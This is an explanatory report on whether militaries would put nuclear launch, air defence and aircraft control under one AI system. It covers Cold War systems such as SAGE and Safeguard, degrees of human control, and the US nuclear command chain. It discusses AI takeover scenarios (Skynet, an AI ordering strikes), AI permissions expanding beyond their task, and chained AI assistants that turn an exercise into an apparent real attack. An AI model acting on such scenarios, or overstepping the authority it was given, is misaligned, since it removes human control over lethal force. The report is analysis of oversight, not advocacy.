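# Would a military give one AI control of both nuclear launch and air defence?

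## What unified control would mean, and how nuclear launch and air defence are commanded

Computers have served both nuclear command and air defence since the 1950s. In each, radars and satellites detect missiles and aircraft, software turns the signals into tracks on a screen, and officers judge what the tracks mean. An air-defence crew may then fire within seconds, while a nuclear launch must wait for a decision by a head of state or government. Armed forces are now buying AI for many parts of this work and for directing drones and piloted aircraft. Some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that a military would eventually put nuclear launch, air defence and aircraft control under one AI system. Some analysts instead expect many separate systems, each with access only to what its task requires.

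It matters which of them is right. If one system could fire everything, a single software fault or intruder might set off all of it. With separate systems, a catastrophe would require several failures at once, or several people acting on the same false report.

### Two expectations

People hold the first expectation largely because of film. In *WarGames* (1983) a computer in charge of US nuclear weapons tries to fight a world war because it mistakes the war for a game, and in *The Terminator* (1984) the superintelligent Skynet uses the US arsenal to eliminate humanity. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020), written for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, makes a more sober case. It found no Pentagon plan that resembled Skynet but identified two pressures towards automation: commanders receive more sensor data than they can read, and faster missiles leave them less time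 to read it. An intercontinental missile allows as much as 30 minutes, and some newer types as little as five. Software would therefore sort the warnings first and later draw up the possible responses, until people had the final say over very little. The magazine *The Nation* imagined one possible outcome, a US-China clash in which the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project to link sensors and units across the services, orders the bombardment of Chinese bases and then retaliates with tactical nuclear weapons. A reader's letter published by the Arms Control Association, *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), gave competition as a further reason. It predicted that states would want AI in command because it would outplay human commanders, as it already outplays the best poker players.

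The defence strategist Peter W. Singer (2026) made the opposite case in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He expects militaries to adopt AI almost everywhere but keep it out of nuclear decisions. His main reason is political. Leaders, especially authoritarian ones, do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. China, for example, reserves launch authority for the chairman of its Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer also argues that militaries have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. AI is useful where forces must repeatedly run through the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) against moving targets, as US forces did when they struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. Nuclear planners aim at large targets that they mostly chose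 long before. He sees two technical obstacles as well, the lack of data on how to fight a nuclear war and the risk that an enemy could feed the machine false inputs. He also cites a US statute and a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, though he concedes that governments can change or ignore laws.

Present practice mostly fits Singer's account. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" while the Pentagon adopted AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because published tenders are unlikely to reveal a state's most secret programmes.

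Singer's argument has weak points. The lack of training data stops a military from teaching a machine nuclear strategy, but a fixed rule for retaliation needs no training data. One reader replied to Singer that the Soviet Union had built something close to such a rule in Perimeter, a system for ordering a strike after the leadership had died. Singer also writes that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons may cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten. He concludes that hurried people will choose badly, but in 2019 two American writers considered the same shrinking window and concluded that a machine should respond. Common Dreams' *No World Leader Wants to Push the Nuclear Button* suggests that a leader might welcome the machine because handing over the decision could spare them the judgement of history. Singer does not consider this motive, but it is speculation and no actual case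 supports it.

AI advice is harder for Singer to dismiss than AI control of launch. He thinks it most unlikely that a leader would even consult an AI about a nuclear strike, but another reader objection was that a president with access to the best-informed adviser in history would surely ask it, if only as one voice among several. The US military has already moved some way in that direction. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, quote US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, as planning to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while a person stays in charge. Klare and Singer could both be right, because Klare's forecast concerns this kind of help and Singer's best arguments concern the power to launch.

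### From sensor to weapon

Nuclear launch, air defence and aircraft control all follow the same five steps. A person or machine must detect an object or event, interpret it, decide on a response, transmit the order and fire. Software can be used at any step, but the consequences differ greatly depending on which one.

Sensing is the most automated step. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars measure an object's position and speed. US early-warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. Other programs could compare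 a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect when a sensor begins to malfunction.

Agahi separates detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, because that judgment depends on the political and military situation. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer who received an electronic warning of a US missile attack in September 1983. The warning was unambiguous, but Petrov doubted it, waited, and told his superiors that he believed it was a computer error, which it was.

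At the decision step, software can list options, rank them or predict their results. *Q&A* (2025), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, names three functions where AI is most likely to be deeply integrated into nuclear command: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, which means re-ranking targets as new intelligence arrives. It also rates these three the riskiest. All three happen before anyone gives an order, so a rule that only a person may order a launch would not restrict them.

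The link that transmits orders must deliver every valid order and never deliver a false one. Nuclear planners call these requirements positive and negative control. The last step is the physical action, such as a crew launching a missile, a battery firing an interceptor, or a drone diving at its target. A guided missile may steer itself after a person has chosen the target, so this step can be automated while people keep tight control over the decision.

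Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order or stop the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, NC3 is a collection of many systems rather than a single machine. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about 204 systems and subsystems, and the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them, according to the retired general Jack Shanahan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

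How much AI these systems contain depends on what counts as AI. Shanahan, who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the same year, the Institute for Security and Technology described AI as long established in NC3. Mishra and Reiner, who work at the institute, also use the term for decades-old programs that identify a launch by fixed rules. Shanahan appears to mean newer systems that learn from data. Under either definition, each tool now in use does one bounded job.

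### Three missions with different clocks

Air defences fire often. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles against Ukrainian cities, or nearly 180 a day, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Each one leaves the defenders seconds or minutes, and a crew that hesitates may lose what it is protecting. The Pentagon has begun to include the risk of delay in its approvals. In a memo signed in September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh that risk alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo speeds up the supply of these weapons but does not change the rules for their operational use.

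Delay can be a safeguard in nuclear command, as it was with Petrov, because nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. A government that wants to fire before incoming warheads land has minutes, but Shanahan notes that leaders in other crises may have days or weeks. An air-defence error can kill a friendly aircrew or let a missile through to a city, but the defenders survive to study it, and engineers can use the record of every engagement to improve the software. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear crises leave almost no such record. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one.

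Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?* objects that tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, blur the line between the two missions. A commander who treats such a weapon as a large artillery shell might want it in the same fast cycle as other weapons. This objection weakens Singer's argument about targets more than his argument about politics, since leaders have strong reasons to keep tight control over the first nuclear use in a war, whatever the size of the warhead.

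Aircraft control, the third function, means telling pilots or drones where to fly, what to look for and what to attack. Demand for common software is greatest here. A strike with one small piloted drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its forces cope with the help of Delta, battlefield software that volunteers began in 2016 as a digital map. Delta now keeps drones out of one another's way, helps to tell friend from foe and runs AI analysis on live video. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that large networked swarms would probably follow over the next several decades.

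Air defence and aircraft control also share airspace and often the same tracks, so the practical case for joining them is much stronger than for joining either to nuclear launch. CSIS wants a single US software layer that covers any service's drones and would eventually handle both offence and defence. It does not propose to include nuclear forces. Even this more limited integration has proved difficult, because the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are each building their own version and drone makers ship software that works best with their own products. Hegseth's answer is a separate Autonomous Warfare Command for robotic systems, which he announced on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (MeriTalk) reports that the command will not exist for about a year. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,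 2026) shows that planners were still working out its basic shape in December.

### Four degrees of unification

"Under one system" can mean several things. Suppose a country has missile batteries for air defence, a fleet of armed drones and a small force of nuclear missiles. At three in the morning, its radars pick up forty objects heading for its coast.

The lowest degree of unification is shared data. The battery commander, the drone controllers and the nuclear warning centre all see the same forty tracks from the same sensors. Each group uses its own software to judge the tracks and its own procedure for acting on them. If a faulty radar adds ten false tracks, all three groups see them.

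With shared advice, one program also recommends what everyone should do. It proposes firing interceptors at twenty-five of the tracks, attacking the ships that launched the raid with drones, and raising the alert level of the nuclear missiles. A different person accepts or refuses each recommendation. The program cannot act on its own recommendations, but if it misreads the raid, all three people now receive a finished plan based on the same mistake.

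Under shared execution, people make the decisions and the program carries them out. It assigns interceptors once the battery commander approves, steers drones once their controllers approve, and passes the order to the missile crews if the head of government orders a nuclear strike. This gives the program a live connection to every kind of weapon, so a bug or an intruder could trigger an order that nobody approved. Safety then depends on whether the crews and the weapons check for a valid approval by some separate means.

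The highest degree is shared release authority. Release authority is the right to order a weapon fired, as distinct from the technical ability to fire it. Here the program holds that right for all three forces. An official switched it on, perhaps weeks earlier, and set the conditions. When the forty tracks meet those conditions, the program fires the interceptors, the drones and the nuclear missiles without anyone approving each use. This is unified control in the strong sense, the kind Skynet has.

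A military can stop at any degree, because each one requires something that the one below it does not. Shared data needs only one-way feeds from sensors to screens. Advice needs software that covers several missions at once. Execution needs outgoing links that can operate weapons. For release authority, a government must stop requiring its own approval, and no engineering advance forces it to do that. The degree can also differ between pairs of missions. The invented country might use shared execution for its batteries and drones but let its nuclear forces only view the common picture.

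NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, is a real case of the lowest degree of unified control. Its Pathfinder system merges data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems, Mishra and Reiner report, and operators use the combined picture to assess threats faster. On 9 November 1979, false data from NORAD set off a response in air defence but apparently not in nuclear forces. A recorded missile-attack scenario went out by mistake beyond the command's headquarters, and air-defence aircraft took off to meet an attack that did not exist. Checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. The aircraft carried no nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert, according to the US diplomatic account that Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* retells. That account calls for some caution because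 it is a government's description of its own mishap.

Keeping the two commands separate at the top does not cancel the effects of sharing systems lower down. Shanahan expects AI to enter the intelligence, sensor and conventional systems next to nuclear command almost everywhere, and fears that leaders may not know it has shaped what they see. The risk is greater where nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same sensors and links, which analysts call entanglement.

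### Loops and permissions

Militaries describe human control in terms of a loop. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds a third category from the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, "human out of the loop", for weapons that select and engage targets with no further intervention. US policy does not ban these weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials have deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible.

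A human "in the loop" or "on the loop" can have less control than those labels imply. Under the directive, a weapon counts as having a human in the loop if an operator has selected "specific target groups", so one approval can cover many shots. A supervisor on the loop has less power to intervene when time is short, and one with ten seconds to review thirty tracks can stop very little. People also tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

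Conventional targeting is moving towards looser human control. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to describe an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The stated reasons are the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Strategic Command's promise on nuclear weapons, as Mishra and Reiner quote it, is wider because it keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which covers the warning as well as the launch.

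The directive on autonomous weapons also leaves a gap that matters for unified control, because it applies to weapon systems and officials usually take that to mean the individual drone or missile. CSIS argues that software which assigns targets to hundreds of drones makes the lethal choice and should fall under the same rules. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that a June 2026 memo from President Trump ordered a new version of the directive and called for AI systems that respect the chain of command.

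A human in the loop checks the decision itself, while limited permissions restrict the connections between steps. A narrowly scoped component is software that does one task and has only the data, connections and permissions it needs for that task. In the invented country, a program that sorts radar tracks could read the radar feeds and write to one display. It would have no link to a launcher, so an error in it could not fire a missile directly. Eurasia Review recommends asking which systems receive any AI tool's output and what those systems may do next, and giving the tool credentials that work for one purpose and then expire.

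Such limits can fail without anyone breaking them. The same commentary describes a hypothetical military exercise that includes a fictional missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second puts the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. Each assistant stays within its task, but the label "exercise" is lost along the way, and the officer at the end receives three reports that seem to confirm one another. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps across several systems on their own, make the problem harder. Shanahan expects that enforcing what they must not do will be far more difficult than directing them to a task.

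An AI system's permissions also tend to grow. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began by finding militant hideouts and expanded well beyond that, as The Nation (2026) recounts. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, a formal programme and in effect the core of its plan to connect all the armed services. CSIS considers the system poorly suited to that larger role because its makers built it for intelligence and targeting, not to run thousands of unmanned aircraft in real time.

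## SAGE and nuclear-armed air defence in the Cold War

The US air-defence network SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment) came closer than any other system a military has built to unified control of nuclear launch and air defence. It entered service in 1958 and ran into the 1980s. Its computers merged radar reports, steered fighter aircraft towards intruders and directed ground-launched BOMARC missiles. Some of these weapons had nuclear warheads.

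The Air Force wanted computers because bombers had become too fast for people to track by hand. In their 1957 account, *Sage*, the designers Everett, Zraket and Bennington complained that methods for handling air traffic had hardly changed since the Second World War. The finished network had hundreds of radars, 24 direction centres and three combat centres, according to MITRE, a research organisation that worked on it. Each direction centre defended one sector, such as the Boston sector, which ran from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. The centre's computer contained almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, and an identical machine stood by in case it failed.

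SAGE was a network of centres rather than a single machine for the whole continent. Each centre had its own computer, weapons to direct and staff of more than a hundred, and computers in neighbouring sectors exchanged data automatically.

### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an unknown aircraft approaches the coast of Maine. Radars on land, ships, aircraft and sea platforms detect it, and telephone lines carry most of their reports to the direction centre as digital pulses. The computer converts the reports to a common coordinate system, combines them into a track and stores the aircraft's position and velocity. Staff enter reports that arrive by voice, and officers supervise the radar inputs and the tracking from separate rooms.

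Next, an operator has to identify the aircraft, using a console that displays a map of the sector. The computer holds the flight plans of expected friendly traffic, which help the operator judge whether the track is hostile. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes how operators called up information about an object and used a light gun, a pointing device held against the screen, to give it an identification number.

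If the aircraft is hostile, an operator chooses a weapon. The computer tracks the weather and which airbases and missile sites are ready, and it can draw predicted interception points on the map. The operator commits a fighter or a missile by pressing keys. If the computer rejects an entry, a small second screen shows the reason.

The computer handles guidance itself, calculating a course to the target and sending steering orders by data link, a radio channel for digital messages. It issues a new order within a few seconds of receiving new information. If the target crosses into the next sector, the computer passes the track to the neighbouring centre so that the interception can continue.

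A fighter pilot still had to fire the aircraft's weapons. BOMARC was an unmanned missile, so the last human decision came before launch, when the operator committed it.

This was shared execution, the third of the four degrees of unification. One program could steer both aircraft and missiles, but only after a person had committed them. The operators depended heavily on the program, which filtered the picture for each console and could force urgent displays onto the screen. According to Everett and his co-authors, people were kept in these jobs because identifying aircraft and committing weapons called for tactical judgment, and because people recognised certain patterns faster than "any of our present computers". The second reason applied to the computers of 1957 and is now largely out of date.

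### Nuclear weapons against bombers

Anti-aircraft weapons of the 1950s often missed, and a nuclear explosion made up for poor aim. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents research by the historian Christopher Bright, reports that air-defence weapons made up as much as one-fifth of the US nuclear arsenal in 1961. Besides BOMARC, they included the fighter-carried Genie rocket and the Army's ground-launched Nike-Hercules. The Air Force later added a nuclear version of its Falcon air-to-air missile, whose warhead weighed only 50 pounds.

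A panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the case for these weapons in a report to President Eisenhower in February 1955. The panel argued that the warheads were small and would explode too high to do much harm on the ground. Firing all of them would release about as much energy as a single strategic weapon. The Air Force made the same point to the public in July 1957, when a fighter fired a live Genie over Nevada and the warhead exploded 18,000 feet above five officers who had volunteered to stand underneath.

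Until 1956, every use of a nuclear weapon required the president's explicit permission. Killian's panel thought there would be too little time to get it in the hectic minutes after a bomber force was detected, and recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". Eisenhower signed such an authorisation on 18 April 1956, allowing the military to use nuclear air-defence weapons in certain emergencies without asking him again.

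The arrangement was secret, but General Earle Partridge, who headed the Continental Air Defense Command, described it to *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957. He said that if a hostile aircraft entered the system he could use, "without reference to anybody, any weapon at our disposal". He added that his staff would probably be on the telephone to others "when the thing went off". Few people noticed until the *New York Times* reported on the interview a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its rules on what officers could tell the press.

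Eisenhower gave this authority to commanders, not to SAGE. The president no longer had to approve each engagement, but human operators, much more junior than he was, still identified aircraft and committed weapons.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington limited the NORAD commander's advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The commander, General John Gerhart, sent a Nike-Hercules battalion to the Miami area, where the rules allowed only conventional warheads. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether those rules overrode his authority, and argued that bombers coming from Cuba would call for the most destructive weapons available. The Joint Chiefs kept the restriction, but said he could use nuclear weapons if events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack.

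The battalion sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles. When a general in the Pentagon's war room asked that week about warheads elsewhere, he learned that most Nike-Hercules sites had almost nothing but nuclear ones. The conventional stock was two warheads at each of 34 sites. Officials could change the rules within a day, but most crews could fire only what the military had bought over the previous years. Bright suggests that air-defence weapons may have been among the most dangerous in the arsenal, because they were so widely spread and commanders could use them without asking. From 1965 the Johnson administration severely restricted NORAD's advance authority, although the last of the weapons stayed in service until 1986.

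No air-defence crew ever fired a nuclear weapon at an intruder. The worst accident on record happened on 7 June 1960, when a helium tank burst at a BOMARC site in New Jersey and started a fire that engulfed a nuclear-armed missile. The accident had nothing to do with command. The site had passed a nuclear safety inspection four days earlier. Searchers found no radiation outside the site's boundaries.

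### Why strategic bombers and missiles stayed apart

SAGE never directed the forces that would have struck the Soviet Union. Those belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which had its own headquarters and chain of command. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the United States gave NORAD the job of detecting and judging an attack and SAC the separate job of responding, to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch. The design of SAGE fits this account. Everett and colleagues list air-defence weapons, neighbouring centres, higher headquarters and civil agencies as the recipients of a direction centre's output, but not SAC's bombers.

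Retaliation could also wait longer than air defence, provided that the forces and someone with the authority to order it survived. Eisenhower worried that nobody with that authority would be reachable.

Eisenhower dealt with this by delegating again, much more cautiously. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) traces a second set of instructions, based on a May 1957 authorisation, for the commander of SAC and the commanders in Europe and the Atlantic. If the Soviet Union launched missiles at the United States and nobody could reach the president, these commanders could respond with nuclear weapons. The permission lapsed as soon as they could contact him or whoever was acting in his place.

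The surviving texts show that Eisenhower wanted this delegated authority to be narrow. A draft published by The President and the Bomb, *"Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons" (Draft)*, ruled out nuclear use against minor attacks and limited the size and number of weapons. The 1959 memo to the head of SAC, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, applied only when urgency "clearly does not permit a specific decision by the president". The still heavily censored version in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covers the case in which a nuclear attack has "in fact occurred", officers have authenticated it by procedures the president approved, and SAC cannot reach the Joint Chiefs.

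Eisenhower edited the drafts of the instructions himself. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and said that giving such power to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But Burr points out that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces abroad, so the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if a Soviet invasion was overwhelming his troops.

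This history counts against part of Peter Singer's argument that leaders do not hand over the most important decision of their lives. Eisenhower handed it over in writing, with conditions, because he feared that otherwise nobody would be able to make it. But he gave it to a few officers he trusted to understand what he meant, and he had a senior Pentagon official meet them to make sure they did. A fixed rule in a computer would not have given him that assurance.

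### Safeguard

By the time SAGE was fully operational in 1963, missiles had replaced bombers as the main threat. An incoming warhead left far less time to respond than a bomber did, so the American system for intercepting warheads was more automatic.

Safeguard protected a field of Minuteman intercontinental missiles in North Dakota. It used two types of nuclear-armed interceptor, Spartan, which intercepted warheads above the atmosphere, and Sprint, which intercepted those that got through. The Army had planned up to twelve sites, but an arms-control treaty with the Soviet Union and decisions in Congress cut the number to one. According to *Chapter 4. SAFEGUARD SYSTEM*, part of a detailed technical history by Bell Laboratories, which developed the system, the designers automated every combat function where this was feasible and worth the cost. The sequence required only one human action,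 releasing the system for use, and otherwise "man is a controller rather than an operator".

*Chapter 12. BALLISTIC MISSILE DEFENSE CENTER* explains that once the president had authorised nuclear use, the air-defence commander's operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, entered a coded Nuclear Employment Authority. The missile-defence centre next door controlled a second coded message, which closed a switch in each missile's launch cell. The firing circuits were physically disconnected until that switch closed. *Chapter 11. DATA PROCESSING SYSTEM* notes that earlier Army safety systems had relied on officers standing close to the weapon, and that Safeguard had to allow a faster release than any system the safety committee had reviewed before.

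After release, the computers identified and tracked the incoming objects, assigned interceptors, launched them and guided them to the point of explosion. Officers at the consoles were on the loop: the system acted without waiting for them, but they could hold fire, break off an engagement or force an interception of a particular target. They had very little time to intervene.

Safeguard therefore reached the fourth degree of unification, shared release authority, within a single mission. After one human decision, it could fire two kinds of nuclear weapon at many targets without anyone approving each shot. SAGE had a broader task and covered a wider range of weapons, including crewed aircraft, but the military gave it less freedom by requiring a person to commit each weapon.

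Safeguard's computer could split into two independent parts, so that one could test the whole system by feeding simulated targets to the other. During such a test, a separate unit cut every command path to the launchers. An incident in 1979, when exercise data caused air-defence aircraft to take off from NORAD bases, shows why this precaution was sensible. However, cutting the launch paths would not have stopped false warnings from spreading to other headquarters.

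Safeguard never faced an attack and operated only briefly. Its developers handed over the command centre in October 1974, and the United States began dismantling the launchers within months of deploying them.

### The Moscow system

The Soviet Union put its nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow, and Russia still has them. Podvig (2017), in *Missile defense in Russia*, dates the first system, the A-35, to the early 1970s. An improved version, the A-35M, went on combat duty at the end of that decade. The military refused to accept the next system, the A-135, after poor tests in 1987, and it did not begin combat duty until 1995.

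*Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (O'Connor, 2009) describes how an A-135 engagement would work in theory. Early-warning radars would detect a missile and send its track to a command centre, which would pass it to Don-2N, a large radar north-east of Moscow. Long-range interceptors would fire first, and short-range ones would attack any missiles that got past them. The first step was automatic, at least for satellite warnings. According to The War Zone's *Take A Rare Look Inside Russia's Doomsday Ballistic Missile Warning System*, a ground centre assesses a satellite's report of a launch, and an alert goes to the missile-defence system at the same time as the warning.

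The Moscow system is good evidence that a second nuclear power connected warning data to nuclear-armed defence. But neither Podvig nor O'Connor describes who had to approve firing the interceptors, so the system is much weaker evidence than Safeguard about human control.

Where the warheads are kept may matter more than the software. Podvig cites reports that the interceptors normally have no warheads fitted. He thinks the warheads are probably in a depot about 80 kilometres from Moscow, and that crews would bring them out in a period of threat. If so, no computer error in peacetime could cause a nuclear interception, because people would first have to drive the warheads to the silos. O'Connor agrees that the nuclear warheads have been removed but presumes that conventional explosives replaced them. Podvig doubts this because conventional interception would require a thorough redesign. Khomenko's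 more recent article for the Ukrainian outlet United24, *Inside Moscow's A-135 Missile Shield, a Soviet-Era System Armed With Nuclear Interceptors*, describes the system as apparently still reliant on nuclear interceptors.

Soviet planners expected little from their missile defences. According to a 1985 memo translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Very modest expectations* (2012), the A-35M could stop a single ballistic missile, and only from some directions, while the A-135 was expected to stop one or two modern intercontinental missiles. The A-135's long-range interceptors left service in the 2000s, leaving only its 68 short-range ones.

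Russia's offensive missiles have their own command system. The Nautilus Institute's *RUSSIA'S NC3 AND EARLY WARNING SYSTEMS* places their central command post in a bunker 30 metres deep at Vlasikha, outside Moscow, with direct links to all the missile units. Perimeter served those forces, not the interceptors.

### How far the precedent reaches

These systems show that a military may connect nuclear weapons to a computer that also directs other weapons. The US Air Force joined air defence, aircraft guidance and nuclear-armed missiles in one network within fifteen years of Hiroshima. It publicised the work in press releases and met little public opposition. The Air Force had too much information and too little time, the same pressure that Michael Klare identifies today.

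The distinction that lasted was between defence and retaliation. A mistaken retaliatory strike would have started a war. Killian's panel could accept a nuclear-armed interceptor because its warhead was small and would explode high in the air, though a false track might still have led to a nuclear explosion over the United States or Canada. That would have been a disaster and, in a crisis, might have looked like the start of a war.

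Neither SAGE nor Safeguard ever faced an attack, so no one knows how well the human checks would have worked. The designers' account shows which decisions they reserved for people, but not how people would have made them during a mass raid.

Safeguard offered the strongest practical reason to connect missile defence to nuclear launch. It guarded Minuteman missiles that the United States would have used to retaliate, and its radars would have been among the first to detect warheads heading for their silos. A direct connection could have saved time by launching the missiles when the defence began to fail, but Bell Laboratories' history records a much looser one. Safeguard sent its warning and attack assessment to the operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, which coordinated with SAC's missile forces. The order to launch those missiles had to come through a different chain of command.

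## The US nuclear command system today

The chain of command that kept Safeguard apart from the Minuteman missiles still exists under different names. Strategic Air Command closed in 1992, and US Strategic Command now plans and directs nuclear strikes. NORAD still judges whether an attack has begun. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and deals with both commands through a command centre in the Pentagon.

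### Some 200 systems and five functions

According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, US nuclear command has about 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, spread across the Air Force, Navy, Army and several joint commands. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components. The numbers probably differ because the two sources distinguish systems from their parts differently.

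The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, gave this equipment five functions, which Hays lists. It must detect an attack and identify its type, adapt war plans to the situation, connect the president and advisers in a conference, carry the president's orders to the forces, and manage those forces. Different equipment does each job. Infrared satellites and large radars detect incoming missiles, and planners at Strategic Command prepare the strike options. A secure telephone network connects senior leaders, while radios, satellites and relay aircraft carry the orders.

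Only some of these divisions began as safety measures. Washington deliberately gave warning and strike to different commands during the Cold War, but many of the other divisions were unplanned. Cortino and Murphy describe how separate parts of the armed services added to the system piece by piece, often without making the pieces work well together. Few people defend divisions that arose this way, and Hays counts fragmented responsibility among the system's main problems. Since 2018 the head of Strategic Command has overseen modernisation of the whole system, and current programmes for ground equipment aim at an integrated design. There is therefore real pressure to connect the system's parts, but it concerns data and communications, not the authority to fire.

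The system's age has also kept its parts separate. The last big upgrade came in the 1980s, and much of the older equipment is analogue, which protects it from some modern cyberattacks. Each digital replacement has to connect to older equipment, and an intruder may be able to exploit the connection.

Other nuclear states have fewer separate systems to connect. India and Pakistan have more centralised systems, with command hubs close to their political centres, according to Saltini and colleagues, which raises the worry that a single failure could disable them. China has little Cold War hardware to replace and can install new technology faster. The many old, separate systems that slow the adoption of AI in the United States may not be an obstacle elsewhere.

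### From a satellite to a launch crew

Hays imagines a large Russian first strike to show how the parts of the command system work together. In this scenario, diplomacy between NATO and Russia has collapsed, hackers have spent months mapping the system's weaknesses, and Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles. US forces have raised their readiness on the five-step DEFCON scale. Satellites then detect heat that could come from launch preparations.

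Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental missile attack at 15 to 30 minutes. The US government publishes no timetable for the steps within that period, so the times below are rough guesses for a 30-minute flight.

In the first minute or two, satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of the rocket motors. Ground stations process the signal and make the first handover by passing a warning to NORAD. Hays thinks a report from these satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

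Officers at several command centres then open a threat conference, a scripted secure call, and first assess the warning data. By about minute ten the missiles have climbed into view of the northern radars, and NORAD's officers can compare the radar tracks with the satellite report. If both show an attack, the call becomes a missile attack conference. NORAD then hands over to the people who can respond: the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the hub for the call.

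The president can order a nuclear strike from a bunker under the White House, from Air Force One or from an E-4B, a command aircraft protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. A military aide is always close by with the "football", a briefcase that contains war plans and secure communications equipment. To give an order, the president selects an option and authenticates it with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". This first authentication only confirms the president's identity, and nobody else has to agree to the order.

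At about minute 20 the Pentagon centre and Strategic Command turn the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted code that includes its own authentication. They send it by several routes at once, including satellite links and ultra-high-frequency radio. Missile submarines stay submerged and listen for very low frequency signals, which penetrate seawater. The E-6B aircraft can transmit these signals by trailing a long wire antenna.

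Finally, the order reaches the crews. Each crew holds sealed authenticators, codes that the military distributes in advance, and checks the message against them. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people must confirm the order independently and act on it together. The military also splits the necessary information between them, so neither could finish the procedure alone. Land-based missile crews use a two-key system. Their missiles could launch within a few minutes, and nobody could disable them after launch. Bombers are slower, but the president can recall them.

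Most US nuclear weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, which prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The lock is separate from the decision to launch. Hays reports that the highest levels of command are believed to hold the codes closely and send them with the authenticated order.

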